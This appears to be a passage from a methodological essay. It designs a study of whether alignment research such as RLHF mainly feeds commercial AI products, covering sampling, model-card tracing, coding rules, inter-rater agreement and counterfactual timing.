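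Statistics on AI safety research mostly count papers and academic citations. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project of CSET, estimates in *The state of global AI safety research* that AI safety makes up 2% of AI research. Safety articles averaged 33 citations, compared with 16 for AI articles as a whole. For 2019 to 2024, ETO's *AI safety* page lists 11,829 articles with American authors and 6,772 with Chinese authors.

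The share is higher at leading institutions. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) examined publications on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 and classed 438 of 3,140 papers from universities (14%) and 255 of 1,272 from companies (20%) as safety and reliability research. These counts show who publishes safety research and how much attention it gets from other researchers, but not whether it is used in products.

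### Records that could replace patents

Several other records name a training method more directly than a patent does.

| Record | What it can show | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Technical reports and system cards | a developer used a named method in a product | developers choose what to disclose |
| Model pages | the papers, data and licence behind an open model | many pages are thin or missing |
| Model family trees | which models descend from one trained with the method | uploaders have to declare the parent |
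| Software dependencies | which projects install a training library | installed code may never run |
| Procurement documents | who bought a system, and for what | they rarely name the training method |

Developers describe a model's tests and risks at release in documents called system cards. These are the best source on closed models, but a company can stop naming the methods it uses at any time.

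Open models leave more evidence. For *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) collected records of 1.86 million models from Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing them. Each record can carry tags that link the model to its licence, research papers, and the parent model it was adapted from. They used the parent tags to draw family trees, one of which starts with a language model from IBM and contains 146 derivatives over five generations.

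A family tree of models could reveal uses of RLHF that citations would miss. If a company trains a model with RLHF and a hospital adapts it to summarise patients' notes, the hospital is using a product of RLHF even if it doesn't mention the method on the model's page. Including adapted models can also distort a count, because a single popular model can add thousands of uses. A careful study would report both the number of model families and the number of individual models.

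The descriptions on these pages, known as model cards, are incomplete. Laufer and colleagues found cards for 67% of models. A derivative's card was about half as long as its parent's, and about 30% of derivatives' cards were labelled as generated by software. Popular models have fewer gaps. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) found that in October 2022 only 43% of models on the site had cards, but those models received 90.5% of the downloads.

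Automatically generated model cards may help with tracing. TRL, Hugging Face's free library for RLHF and DPO, can generate a card that names the training method and cites the paper behind it. These cards are uniform, so a program can find them. But because the citation is automatic, it is weak evidence that the uploader knows of the paper.

Other tags are less dependable. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) reports that 533,095 of the 1,048,575 models in its collection, or 51%, had no tag for their task. That total is exactly the number of rows that fit below the header of an Excel sheet, and the site had over two million models, so a spreadsheet may have cut the list short. The share might differ for the models left out.

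Licences also change between parent and child models. Laufer and colleagues compared 320,065 parent-child pairs and found different licences in 15% of them. The changes were mostly from restrictive licences to permissive ones, sometimes in apparent breach of the parent's terms. Peng and colleagues found that the non-commercial terms of face datasets changed in the same way.

Other projects have built links between these records. *ModelTables* (2025) describes a program that follows references from model cards to code pages and research papers. *Learning From the Best* (2026) mentions the PeaTMOSS dataset, which connects models to the GitHub projects that use them. With both, a researcher could trace a paper to a model, and the model to an application, as long as everything is public.

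Procurement records would help identify buyers. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed how much a contract can reveal about permitted uses, but a contract lists the product, not the papers behind it. To connect a buyer to those papers, a researcher would have to combine the contract with the product's system card.

### Choosing the papers

A study of alignment research should start from a random sample of papers rather than from RLHF, because it is already well known that RLHF is used.

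Drawing the sample requires a definition of alignment research, and there is no agreed one. ETO had to write its own definition of AI safety, as *How we define AI safety tools* explains. Staff used drafts of the definition to label articles, and ETO revised the wording over several rounds. A study of alignment could do the same and publish the final definition before tracing any paper. *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (Toner and Acharya, 2022) offers a starting point for grouping the papers. It covers robustness, interpretability and reward learning, which includes RLHF.

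The team could draw a sample of 200 alignment papers from 2018 to 2022, which would leave at least four years for uses to appear. The sample should include some preprints and blog posts, since much alignment research is never published in a journal. It would still lack unpublished company research. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), which found 80 safety papers from leading companies, acknowledges the same gap.

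The team then needs 200 comparison papers that are not about alignment. Without them, nobody could tell whether a 30% rate of commercial use was high. Each comparison paper should match an alignment paper in year, subject, type of employer, and whether the authors released code. It should also have a similar number of citations in its first year. Later citations would be a bad basis for matching, because use in a famous product can lead to more of them.

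### Fixing the definitions

The definition of surveillance decides much of the result in the vision studies, and the definition of a "use" would have as much influence here. The team should publish its rules before it looks at any records. They might look like this:

| Use | Counts if a record shows | Does not count |
|---|---|---|
| Reducing harm | fewer harmful outputs, or more misuse caught, in a test | a statement that the method "improves safety" |
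| Making a product more useful | users or paid judges prefer the product with the method | a research demonstration with no users |
| Raising capability | a higher score on tasks with checkable answers | a more pleasant style |
| Enforcing content rules | training or filtering that applies a government's or company's list of unwanted content | a refusal that the records do not connect to any such rule |

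A use can belong to several groups. For example, a chatbot that stops insulting people does less harm and is also easier to sell, which was Habryka's point about controversial remarks. If the team assigned each use to only one group, the result would largely depend on how it chose between harm reduction and usefulness. The team should instead record every group that applies, and report separately how many uses only made products more useful or capable.

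Content rules will cause the most arguments. Refusing to explain how to build a bomb, for example, follows a company's policy and also protects people. The team could treat a rule as harm reduction if breaking it would hurt somebody outside the organisation that wrote it, and as content enforcement if the rule mainly protects that organisation's reputation or power, though some rules do both.

### Two coders and an answer key

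Two people should classify every use separately, without seeing whether it came from an alignment paper. (They will recognise the famous ones.) Their rate of agreement needs a correction for luck, and the usual one is Cohen's kappa:

- Kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If the coders agree on 80% of uses and would agree on 60% by guessing, kappa is 0.2 ÷ 0.4, or 0.5. A score that mediocre is a reason to rewrite the rules and test them on new papers before the main count.

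The team should also measure how many of the uses it finds are real and how many real uses it misses. For precision, it could ask developers to confirm 100 of the uses it found. For recall, it could ask 30 developers which methods they used, before searching for those methods in the records. Nagaoka and Yamauchi similarly surveyed Japanese inventors to find how often patents omit an important source. Companies with closed models may not answer, so the study should report results for open and closed developers separately.

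An error that affects one group of papers more than the other would be worse than a high error rate overall. Many alignment researchers work for the companies that write system cards, and those companies probably credit their own staff more often than outsiders, so the search would find a larger share of the uses of alignment papers than of comparison papers. Matching on employer reduces this bias, and checking recall separately for each group would show how much remains.

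### Testing whether the use would have arisen anyway

The team could measure how long each method preceded its earliest independent equivalent, as it would for computer vision methods. Independence needs a strict definition. Habryka excluded Anthropic's early work on RLHF because many of the people had come from OpenAI. The 2017 paper has authors from both OpenAI and DeepMind, so later work at either company does not count as independent. The team would have to look for equivalents at universities, Chinese companies and other laboratories.

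Christiano and colleagues cite a long line of earlier research on learning from human ratings and say their algorithm follows the same basic approach as work from 2012 and 2014. Their main contribution was to make it work with large neural networks on much harder tasks. Without their paper, other researchers in 2017 could therefore easily have found the idea elsewhere, but they may not have found a working system.

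The team also has to know how good the substitute was. It could train four copies of one open language model: one on written examples, one on the answers that people rated highest, one with RLHF, and one with DPO. Judges would then compare the copies for usefulness and harmful answers. This would settle the question Christiano and Habryka tried to answer from text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, without the doubt about different training data.

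Both numbers are necessary. Suppose, using invented figures, that people preferred the RLHF copy to the best substitute in 60 of 100 comparisons, and that nobody else would have developed RLHF for another 18 months. Alignment researchers would then have given companies a moderately better product for 18 months. If people chose the substitute just as often as the RLHF copy, RLHF would have made little difference to usefulness, however long others would have taken to develop it. The same calculation applies to harm, so a method that reduced harmful answers no better than its substitute would deserve little credit for safety.

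### Results for and against the complaint

Three results together would support the claim that alignment research mainly speeds up products. First, more than half of the documented uses of alignment papers would make products more useful or capable without any measured reduction in harm. Second, such uses would be at least as common for alignment papers as for the comparison papers. Third, the alignment methods would arrive well before independent equivalents, perhaps by a year or more, and work clearly better than the substitutes.

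The claim would look wrong if most uses came with a measured reduction in harm that substitutes could not match, or if companies used alignment papers in products much less often than comparison papers. It would also fail if commercial uses were common but somebody else would have supplied the same method within a few months, because the research could not then have sped up a product by much.

With 200 papers in each group, the margin of error for the difference between groups is roughly 10 percentage points, so chance alone could produce a difference about as large as 40% versus 50%. If only a tenth of the papers had any documented use, each group would have about 20, far too few to divide into four kinds. The team would then need a larger sample, drawn by the same rules.

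The answer could also depend on whether each paper counts equally. Most alignment papers probably have no documented use, while hundreds of millions of people have used models trained with RLHF. If papers were weighted by number of users, the result could depend almost entirely on RLHF, so the team should calculate the result with and without RLHF and its successors. If commercial uses were in the majority only when RLHF was included, the complaint would be true of that line of work but not of the rest of the field.
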